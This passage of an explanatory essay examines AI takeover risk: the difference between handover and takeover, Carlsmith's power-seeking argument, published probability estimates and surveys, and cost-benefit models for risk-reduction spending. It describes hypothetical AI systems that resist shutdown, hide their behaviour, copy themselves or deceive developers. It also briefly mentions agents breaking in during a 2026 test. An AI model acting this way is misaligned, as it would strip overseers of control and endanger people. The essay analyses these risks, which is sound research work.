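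The evidence indicates that some Anthropic employees favour a handover, but the Axios report did not establish how many, and Amodei publicly opposes letting AI govern. The executives' statements are not strong evidence of what they privately believe, because Anthropic had sold shares to the public only a week earlier, and Mills reported that some AI leaders feared talk of a handover would feed a political backlash.

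### When does a handover become a takeover?

Amodei's distinction is clear in simple cases. A self-driving car completes a task but doesn't govern its passenger, who still chooses the destination. The distinction is harder to apply when many tasks together amount to governing. If AI systems forecast tax revenue, draft the budget, audit the spending and advise the legislators who vote on it, each system is only completing a task, yet the legislators may have little left to decide. A possible economy that Amodei described earlier, in a 2024 essay, is also hard to classify. In it, AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. Distributing resources could be called a task, but deciding what to reward is a central question of politics.

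A better test, which Sienicki and Sienicki apply to disempowerment, is whether people keep a realistic way to take the power back. Suppose the world's governments let AI systems run their treasuries for ten years and give a court the authority to end the arrangement at any time. This is not a takeover. But if no human knows how to run a treasury after ten years, and switching the systems off would stop every pension and salary, the court still has its authority but can't realistically use it. If the same thing happened to armies, power grids and food supplies, part A would hold, even though people had agreed to every step.

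Consent doesn't matter under Baum's definition, but it can matter under Greenblatt's, which excludes power gained through honest trade. Baum's approach seems better for classifying the outcome, because people who can't reverse a decision are in the same position whether or not they agreed to it. Consent still affects whether the handover wronged anyone.

| Case | Who ends up in control? | What happens to people? | Can anyone reverse it? | How fast? | Does it count as an AI takeover catastrophe? |
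|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | One person or a small group | Most lose all political power | Perhaps not | Suddenly or over years | No, because people are still in control |
| Coup whose AI systems outlive the rulers | AI systems that follow old orders | It depends on the orders | Probably not | When the last ruler dies | Yes, if the orders cause severe harm |
| Handover that people can revoke | People, who delegate to AI systems | It depends on how well the systems work | Yes | Usually gradually | No |
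| Handover that people can't revoke | AI systems | They may live well or badly | No | In one decision or many small ones | Only if it also causes severe harm |

People would struggle to give proper consent to a permanent handover. They would need to understand what they were agreeing to, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. They might also agree partly because the AI system had persuaded them to give it power. Voters can replace a government they regret electing, but MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI could enforce some agreements indefinitely, even if every party came to regret them. A permanent handover would also bind people who were not yet born.

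So far, hardly anyone outside the industry has had a say. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a major AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity. He would have preferred another outcome but thought this one much better than everyone dying, and he sounded as if someone else had already settled the matter. Torres (2026) objects in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent. Williams thinks a handover is extremely unpopular with the public but has wide support among people who work on AI safety.

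A vote would be a much better basis for a handover than developers resigning themselves to one, but it would matter who could vote. If one country chose to give AI systems permanent control of its army and economy, and those systems later came to dominate the world, people in every other country would have lost control of their future without being asked.

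## Joseph Carlsmith's argument that AI takeover is likely enough to matter

AI systems might take power that nobody meant to give them, whereas coups and handovers begin with people deciding who should hold power. Carlsmith (2021) wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He broke the argument for this danger into six premises, gave each a probability, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%.

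### Why a misaligned system might seek power

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean the sort of thing that helps many different agents achieve many different goals, such as money, computers, energy and influence. An AI system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes would both do better with more computers, and neither could achieve its goal if people switched it off. This tendency for different goals to require the same intermediate steps is called *instrumental convergence*. The usual list of steps, which Carlsmith takes from Bostrom, is staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources.

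A misaligned system does not always seek power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town could be badly hurt, but engineers could fix the problem. The system would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or stopped the engineers from taking control of the grid.

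That resistance is what separates a takeover from an ordinary accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up. A power-seeking AI system might hide its behaviour, copy itself or turn people against each other. Engineers have made aircraft safer by studying crashes and correcting what went wrong, which works because nothing resists the investigation and the fixes can be applied to later flights. If an AI system won a struggle for control, nobody would be able to apply what they had learned.

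Some evidence suggests that AI systems can learn to control resources without being directly rewarded for it. OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them. Both teams learned to take control of the objects, and the hiders locked up ramps that were useful mainly to their opponents. But the game was simple, and Carlsmith notes that it is unclear how much the players were planning.

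Instrumental convergence also depends on a system's goals and how it reasons. A system whose goals cover only the next five minutes has little use for power next year. Training might produce systems that never consider seizing power, since developers will try hard to eliminate any such behaviour they can see. Carlsmith accepts this possibility but suspects it would be hard to achieve, because the system would have to understand that power would help it and consistently ignore this.

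Critics point out that plenty of intelligent people show no interest in ruling anyone. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how much effort it takes to gain power. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People are also restrained by laws, moral scruples and rivals about as capable as they are. The reply is convincing, but if circumstances restrain people, monitoring and limited access might restrain a misaligned AI system too, at least until it became capable enough to get around them.

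### Six premises and a 5% chance

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
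|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
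| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

The two 40% figures lower the total most. The first concerns the difficulty of building safe systems. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to make a system that would never seek power under any conditions, but a system only has to behave well in the conditions it meets. He also expected testing to catch many problems unless systems actively deceived their developers. The second figure concerns the step from damage to disempowerment. Carlsmith noted that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Serious failures could also provoke a strong response, just as nuclear accidents turned countries away from nuclear power.

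Carlsmith didn't claim much precision. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Progress in AI can raise the estimate even without new evidence about misalignment. Someone who is now certain that developers can build such systems and have strong incentives to do so would multiply only the last four probabilities and get 9.9%, nearly double the original result.

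### Would disempowerment be a catastrophe?

The first five premises are predictions about what people and AI systems will do, while the sixth is a value judgment about the outcome. Carlsmith gave the sixth a 95% probability and admitted that he hadn't thought about it very much.

Someone could reject it if they expect AI systems to create a good future themselves, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds would recognise the same moral truths. Carlsmith doubts this, arguing that if a programmer builds a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to conclude that it ought to win. He finds other grounds for optimism harder to assess, such as the possibility that the AI systems would be conscious and happy. He also doesn't think humans have a deep right to rule over AI. Sharing power might be the right choice, but he wants people to make it deliberately and with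 full knowledge.

Lowering the probability of this premise from 95% to 50% would only reduce the total from 5.1% to 2.7%. Reducing it to about 0.5% would require 90% confidence that permanent, involuntary disempowerment would *not* be an existential catastrophe, which is hard to justify when nobody knows what goals the AI systems would have.

The choice of which outcome to estimate matters more than the exact percentage. Carlsmith's 2021 figures give a 5.4% chance of disempowerment by this route. Greenblatt thinks a takeover would have about a one-in-four chance of killing everyone, and combining the two estimates gives about a 1.4% chance of extinction.

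### Does multiplying the premises make the risk look too small?

Multiplying many probabilities can produce a small number even when each one is high. Ten premises at 90% each give a total of 35%, so an author who is reluctant to write "99%" can lower the result just by adding steps. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy".

It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Most people would find total disempowerment very unlikely today, but the fifth premise concerns its likelihood in a world where power-seeking AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage that people failed to prevent. A reader who forgot that condition and put the likelihood at 10% would get an overall probability of 1.3%.

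Carlsmith accepts both concerns. He agrees that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, for instance if researchers built a dangerous system out of curiosity without a strong commercial incentive. He therefore treats the result as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He says this is weak reassurance because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. Using fewer premises can also hide necessary conditions.

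*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a more basic objection, that Carlsmith breaks down the ways to avoid a catastrophe when he should consider what it would take to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The review compares this objection to a concern of the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks it may be more natural to see many separate routes to disaster than a single chain of steps.

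The difference can be very large. If safety requires five things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all five do is 33%, which leaves a 67% risk. But in Carlsmith's structure, the catastrophe fails to happen if any one premise is false. He also rewrote the premises in positive terms, but that version has the same structure, so it doesn't answer the objection.

Which structure fits better depends on whether a single success would prevent the catastrophe. It might if systems that don't seek power turned out to be easy to build, but one company's caution would not be enough if its competitors kept deploying dangerous systems. The real situation probably has elements of both structures, so 5% could easily be too low, but the objection doesn't establish a better number.

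### How well grounded are the premises?

Carlsmith had no record of past takeovers to draw on, and his probabilities are personal judgements about loosely defined events. He also doubts them because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and because he discusses the subject mostly with people who already worry about it.

Carlsmith defends the numbers as a way to make disagreement productive. Two people who both call the risk "significant" may have 2% and 60% in mind, and going through the premises helps them find where they disagree. He also argues that refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem, because deciding whether to prepare for a danger already involves a judgment about how likely it is. This defence works better for using numbers in an argument than for putting them directly into policy, where a figure that could be 1% or 40% might support very different levels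 of spending.

Better evidence could narrow the range. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto narrower claims, including whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they can tell training from deployment. Researchers can test such claims on existing models, but nobody can safely test whether AI systems would disempower humanity.

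### Christiano's estimates separate takeover, mass death and a ruined future

People often reduce a view about AI risk to one number, "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability of a catastrophe from AI. Christiano is a good example of what this hides. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed him at 10–20%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 46%. The second number comes from a set of estimates Christiano published in 2023, in which he gave different probabilities for different events:

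- **AI takeover: 22%.** This consists of a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, a figure that *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* also reproduces, and a 7% chance that smarter systems built by those systems do so later.
- **Most people die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%.** He attributed 11 percentage points of this to a takeover, which leaves 9 for other causes. By "powerful" he meant able to make human labour obsolete.
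- **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%.** This includes bad futures in which people survive.

So Christiano thought that about half of takeovers would leave most people alive. At least 24 of the 46 percentage points he assigned to a ruined future involved no takeover. Someone trying to prevent mass death and someone trying to protect humanity's long-term future could accept all these figures and still set different priorities.

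The estimates assumed that people would try to prevent disaster. Christiano guessed that with no effort to avoid a takeover, the 15% would be more like 50%. He warned readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", because he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

### The warnings of 2026

By November 2026 Christiano was much more alarmed. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. This definition closely matches part A of Baum's.

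He was reluctant to say exactly what "high" meant, but called the chance "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even if they did. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate for the coming year.

According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he also saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there would be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. In Baum's terms, this is close to *P*<sub>T</sub>, the probability that a system can take over. If the 10% estimate also assumed no slowdown, the two figures would together imply that such a system had roughly a 30% chance of actually taking over in that time.

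Christiano treated death as a separate question from takeover. He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during or shortly after a takeover, and he thought a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Wells's subtitle presents Christiano's message as "AI will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim than either remark. If someone had a 30% chance of dying because of AI and a smaller chance of dying from each other cause, AI would be their most likely cause of death, but they would still probably die of something else.

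Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported his estimate in September 2026, after a colleague of his had resigned over similar concerns. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the period as the next ten years. If takeover were the only route to extinction, and killed everyone a quarter of the time as Greenblatt estimates, a 10% chance of extinction would imply a 40% chance of takeover. Hubinger's estimate is therefore more pessimistic than an equal estimate for takeover.

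Both men are giving personal judgements, though they know the technology well and Christiano made his warning after joining OpenAI's board. Christiano said that developments over the previous three to six months looked like what one might expect to see shortly before something very bad happened. That explains why he changed his mind, but it does not establish that 50% is a better estimate than, say, 10%.

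### What the expert surveys measure

Surveys can show whether such fears are unusual, but the most cited one has no question about takeover. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, was how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

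The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high estimates. If nine people put the chance of disaster at 5% and a tenth person put it at 95%, the median would be 5% and the mean 14%, both far below the tenth person's estimate.

The question also combines two outcomes. A researcher who fears an AI-designed pathogen and one who expects AI systems to take power but spare people might both answer 10%, but only the second would be predicting a takeover.

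Another version of the question asked about "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that this share ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question.

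Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way AI Impacts framed its question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey used four precise versions of the question, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is good evidence that the answer doesn't depend on one choice of words. But asking about extinction at all may encourage respondents to take it more seriously, and many of them may never have considered the question before.

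The results depend at least as much on who answers. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk and AI safety communities gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Both groups consisted largely of people who already cared about the issue. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 language models the 2023 question. Since the models learn from what people write, their agreement is not independent evidence.

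In a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, Sandle (2026) reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Respondents might favour this because of job losses or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't give a probability of takeover either.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey from May and June 2026 can be compared more directly with Christiano's estimate. Its median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly. For 2030, the estimate was 1% even with rapid progress. If Christiano still thinks that half of takeovers would kill most people, his roughly even odds of takeover imply about a 25% chance of mass death within three years. Different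 definitions can't explain a gap that large. Timing may explain part of it, since the experts answered before most of the developments that alarmed him, but they probably also disagree with him about how dangerous advanced AI is.

| Estimate | Who ends up in control? | What happens to people? | Can anyone reverse it? | How fast? | Must it be an AI takeover catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
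| Carlsmith: existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | AI systems | They lose power and may die | No | Suddenly or gradually, by 2070 | No, because they might live well |
| Christiano (2026): takeover | AI systems | They lose self-determination, and many may die | Probably not | Within three years | No, for the same reason |
| Hubinger: extinction | Not specified | Everyone dies | No | Within ten years | No, because people could cause it with AI |
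| AI Impacts: extinction or severe disempowerment | Not specified | They die out or permanently lose power | No | No time limit | No, because it covers several outcomes |
| Forecasting Research Institute: global catastrophe | Not specified | More than a tenth die | Possibly | Within a five-year period | No, because it doesn't require a takeover |

### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' differing risk estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. Their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think people could simply switch off a misbehaving system. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. This is largely a disagreement about Carlsmith's starting point, since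 a tool without goals of its own has no reason to seek power.

About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought that people generally overstate those risks. These views are compatible, because a risk can be both overstated and serious.

Most respondents knew almost nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea on which Carlsmith's power-seeking argument depends. Field writes that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 63% said they had never heard of it or had heard only the name, so 37% knew at least a little. The respondents least familiar with the idea were also the least concerned.

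Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts better would help. But the correlation doesn't show that learning the argument makes people worry, because people who already worry are more likely to read about it. The sample was small, with only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme. A more informative survey would explain the argument first and then ask separately about takeover, extinction and disempowerment, with a date for each.

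## Charles Jones's calculation of what reducing the risk is worth

How much to spend on preventing a catastrophe depends on its probability, what people would lose, and how much the money would reduce the risk. One argument for heavy spending counts everyone who might live in the future, but Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has modeled another that counts only people alive now.

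### Counting future generations

If Bostrom is right that extinction would prevent at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, even a tiny cut in the risk looks more valuable than saving millions of people today. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar case. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the chance of one from AI over the next century at 10%.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, objects that surviving one danger doesn't guarantee a long future. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he points out that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row to last another billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of that, it would need to keep the risk of extinction to about two in a million per century. Ord's estimate for this century is nearly 100,000 times as high.

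Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) puts the objection into a simple model. Each century of human life has value *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries' worth of human life if *r* is 20% and nearly 1,000 if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth only *f* × *v*, or one century's worth of life if the risk is removed completely, because the survivors face the same risk again in the next century.

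The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasted 20 centuries, the same cut would be worth only three. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon, since new technologies may keep bringing new dangers. But he leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks, which is a large exception when the risk is AI takeover.

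Thorstad's model caps the value of reducing this century's risk at the value of one century of human life. Even so, lowering that risk from 20% to 19.9% is worth half a year of life for all of humanity. His objection is strong against the claim that work to reduce the risk outweighs everything else, but it gives much less reason to doubt that the work is worth paying for.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that if the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk. Governments might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this, so a democratic government couldn't base its policy on the argument. Shulman and Thornley prefer to count the people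 who are already alive.

### Jones's sum for people alive now

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the American response to COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people. Nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount, but the response suggests that people will pay heavily to avoid a small chance of death.

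U.S. agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. They base the figure on what people pay to avoid small risks or accept to take them, such as the extra wages in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. By the same reasoning, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of U.S. GDP per head (about $85,000). But the $100,000 covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Jones suggests that paying 5–10% of income each year could be reasonable if the danger is 10 to 20 years away.

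That would be the price of removing the whole risk, which money may not be able to do. In Jones's model, the risk of extinction falls with spending like this:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−α*Nx*</sup>

Here δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share when *N* people each spend *x*. Jones's baseline is a one-time 1% risk, ten years away. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, so it can lower the risk to 0.5% but no further. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%.

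With these inputs, the model's best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Other inputs give different answers:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
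| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The optimal amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them.

These results look too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model weighs the benefit of ten years of spending against only one year of lost consumption. If the model counted all ten years of cost, optimal spending in the baseline would be zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The simulations have the same problem. Gilson (2026)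 reported that Jones still gave the 8% average in a January 2026 interview.

This doesn't refute the basic argument for spending. The baseline assumption is that spending a whole year of U.S. output would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. If the first few billion dollars lowered the risk by much more per dollar, they could easily be worth spending.

### Which input drives the answer?

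A simpler calculation avoids the problem. Spending 1% of U.S. GDP for one year would cost about $850 per person. With a life valued at $10 million, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.0085 percentage points. The probabilities below are invented.

| Risk without the spending | Share of the risk it removes | Fall in risk | Worth per person | Worth $850? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
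| 1% | One tenth | 0.1 points | $10,000 | Yes, easily |
| 0.01% | One tenth | 0.001 points | $100 | No |
| 1% | One thousandth | 0.001 points | $100 | No |
| 10% | One thousandth | 0.01 points | $1,000 | Just |

Probability and effectiveness matter equally because the calculation multiplies them. Someone who thinks a takeover is quite likely can reasonably oppose a programme that would barely reduce the risk. In Jones's model too, even with the cost counted his way, the best level of spending falls to zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if money is a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

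The value of a life makes less difference than the probability of catastrophe, because Jones's range runs only from $5 million to $15 million, while estimates of the probability vary by a factor of 100 or more. The effectiveness of spending is the least well-supported input, because Jones assumes a range for how much risk each dollar removes, whereas forecasters have tried to estimate the probability. His finding that a third of simulations favour no spending depends on that assumed range, so it doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that spending would be wasted.

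### Shulman and Thornley's case for governments

Shulman and Thornley apply the same valuation to a specific package. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. Using mainly Ord's estimates, they put an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

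Their package includes vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. At least 5 of every 9 people would die in the catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
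2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes the cost-benefit test even though the calculation uses a low value of life and a high discount rate. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. If the package reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, and the other inputs are less cautious, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

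The 0.1 points are Shulman and Thornley's judgement, however. They suggest that, across thousands of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. This is plausible, but it assumes that money is far more effective than in Jones's baseline, where $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points.

Most of the money would also go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so the whole package could be worthwhile even if the AI spending isn't. By their method, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.0016 percentage points, or one chance in 60,000.

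### When a smaller harm comes first

The same method can favour spending on a much smaller harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw in a chatbot will certainly contribute to 20 deaths, and a $1 million safeguard would prevent them all. At $10 million a life, the benefit is $200 million, or 200 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley cautiously estimate that the benefit of their package is 1.6 times its cost, so a funder with only $1 million should pay for the safeguard.

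The comparison is closer if foreign lives count. The safeguard costs $50,000 per life saved. The catastrophe package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved but only $80,000 per life worldwide, or $16,000 if it lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Spending more than the first million dollars on the safeguard also fixes nothing further. A government could pay for both, and cost-benefit analysis doesn't justify neglecting cheap, certain improvements just because a larger danger exists.

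Other ways of saving lives can cost even less. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. If a takeover would kill about half of humanity, as Greenblatt estimates, $1 billion spent on preventing one would have to lower its probability by 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000, to save as many lives in expectation. That may be achievable, but nobody has measured how much such spending would lower the probability.

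None of the catastrophe calculations concerns takeover alone:

| Case | Who ends up in control? | What happens to people? | Can anyone reverse it? | How fast? | Does it count as an AI takeover catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ord: existential catastrophe | Not specified | They die out or permanently lose a good future | No | Any speed | Only if AI systems take control and severely harm people |
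| Jones: extinction from AI | AI systems, or nobody after an AI-designed virus | Everyone dies | No | One event, 5 to 20 years away | Only if AI systems take control |
| Shulman and Thornley: global catastrophe | Not specified | At least 5 billion die | Possibly | Within a decade | Only if AI systems cause it by taking control |
| The chatbot flaw | Nobody new | Twenty people die | No, but a safeguard could prevent it | Not specified | No |

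### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not make such calculations at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in only a few ways. Insurers use records of past accidents and astronomers can model asteroid impacts with physics, but there are no past AI extinctions to draw on and nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

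In a 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the forecasters gave almost zero. This disagreement can reverse a spending decision. If spending $850 a person removed 1% of the risk, that reduction would be worth $12,000 to someone who accepts the 12% estimate but only $380, less than it cost, to someone who accepts 0.38%.

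A good track record doesn't show which forecaster is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and a second who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. With a common scoring method, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies, much as Carlsmith does, that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% two weeks before it happened, while some commentators were still ruling it out. This is a useful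 example of forecasting an unusual event, but it gives little reason to trust an estimate of extinction by 2100, because the Ukraine question had an answer within months.

Governments need estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single figure can make a guess look like a measurement. A reasonable compromise is to check whether a policy makes sense across the range of estimates, and to demand more evidence for policies that restrict freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That objection applies more strongly to banning open models than to funding research.

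### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They expect companies to trust AI systems with important decisions only after the systems have done well with less important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. They see deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix.

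The break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026 is some evidence against relying on this process, because OpenAI only realised afterwards what had happened. But the break-in happened during a test, and people kept control.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on *resilience*, the capacity to limit and recover from harm. They favour early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on AI risks, all of which would help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. They also favour making AI widely available, though they accept that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

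Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), argues that restricting access to powerful models gains only a few months, because openly available models soon catch up. They would rather help hospitals and power grids find their security flaws and have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. They think governments underinvest in such measures because many agencies have to cooperate and legislators have to provide the money, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

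Resilience works best against harms that leave people able to respond. Better-defended power grids would make a takeover harder, but recovery plans would help little after one had succeeded. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) criticises the case for treating AI as normal on other grounds, including the danger of engineered pathogens. The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor reject Jones's kind of calculation, but they also want more money for research on AI risks, with more of it going to questions such as how criminals actually use AI.

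### How neglected is the problem?

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Spending has grown quickly since then. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts about $34 million in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, of which about $29 million (86%) went to AI work.

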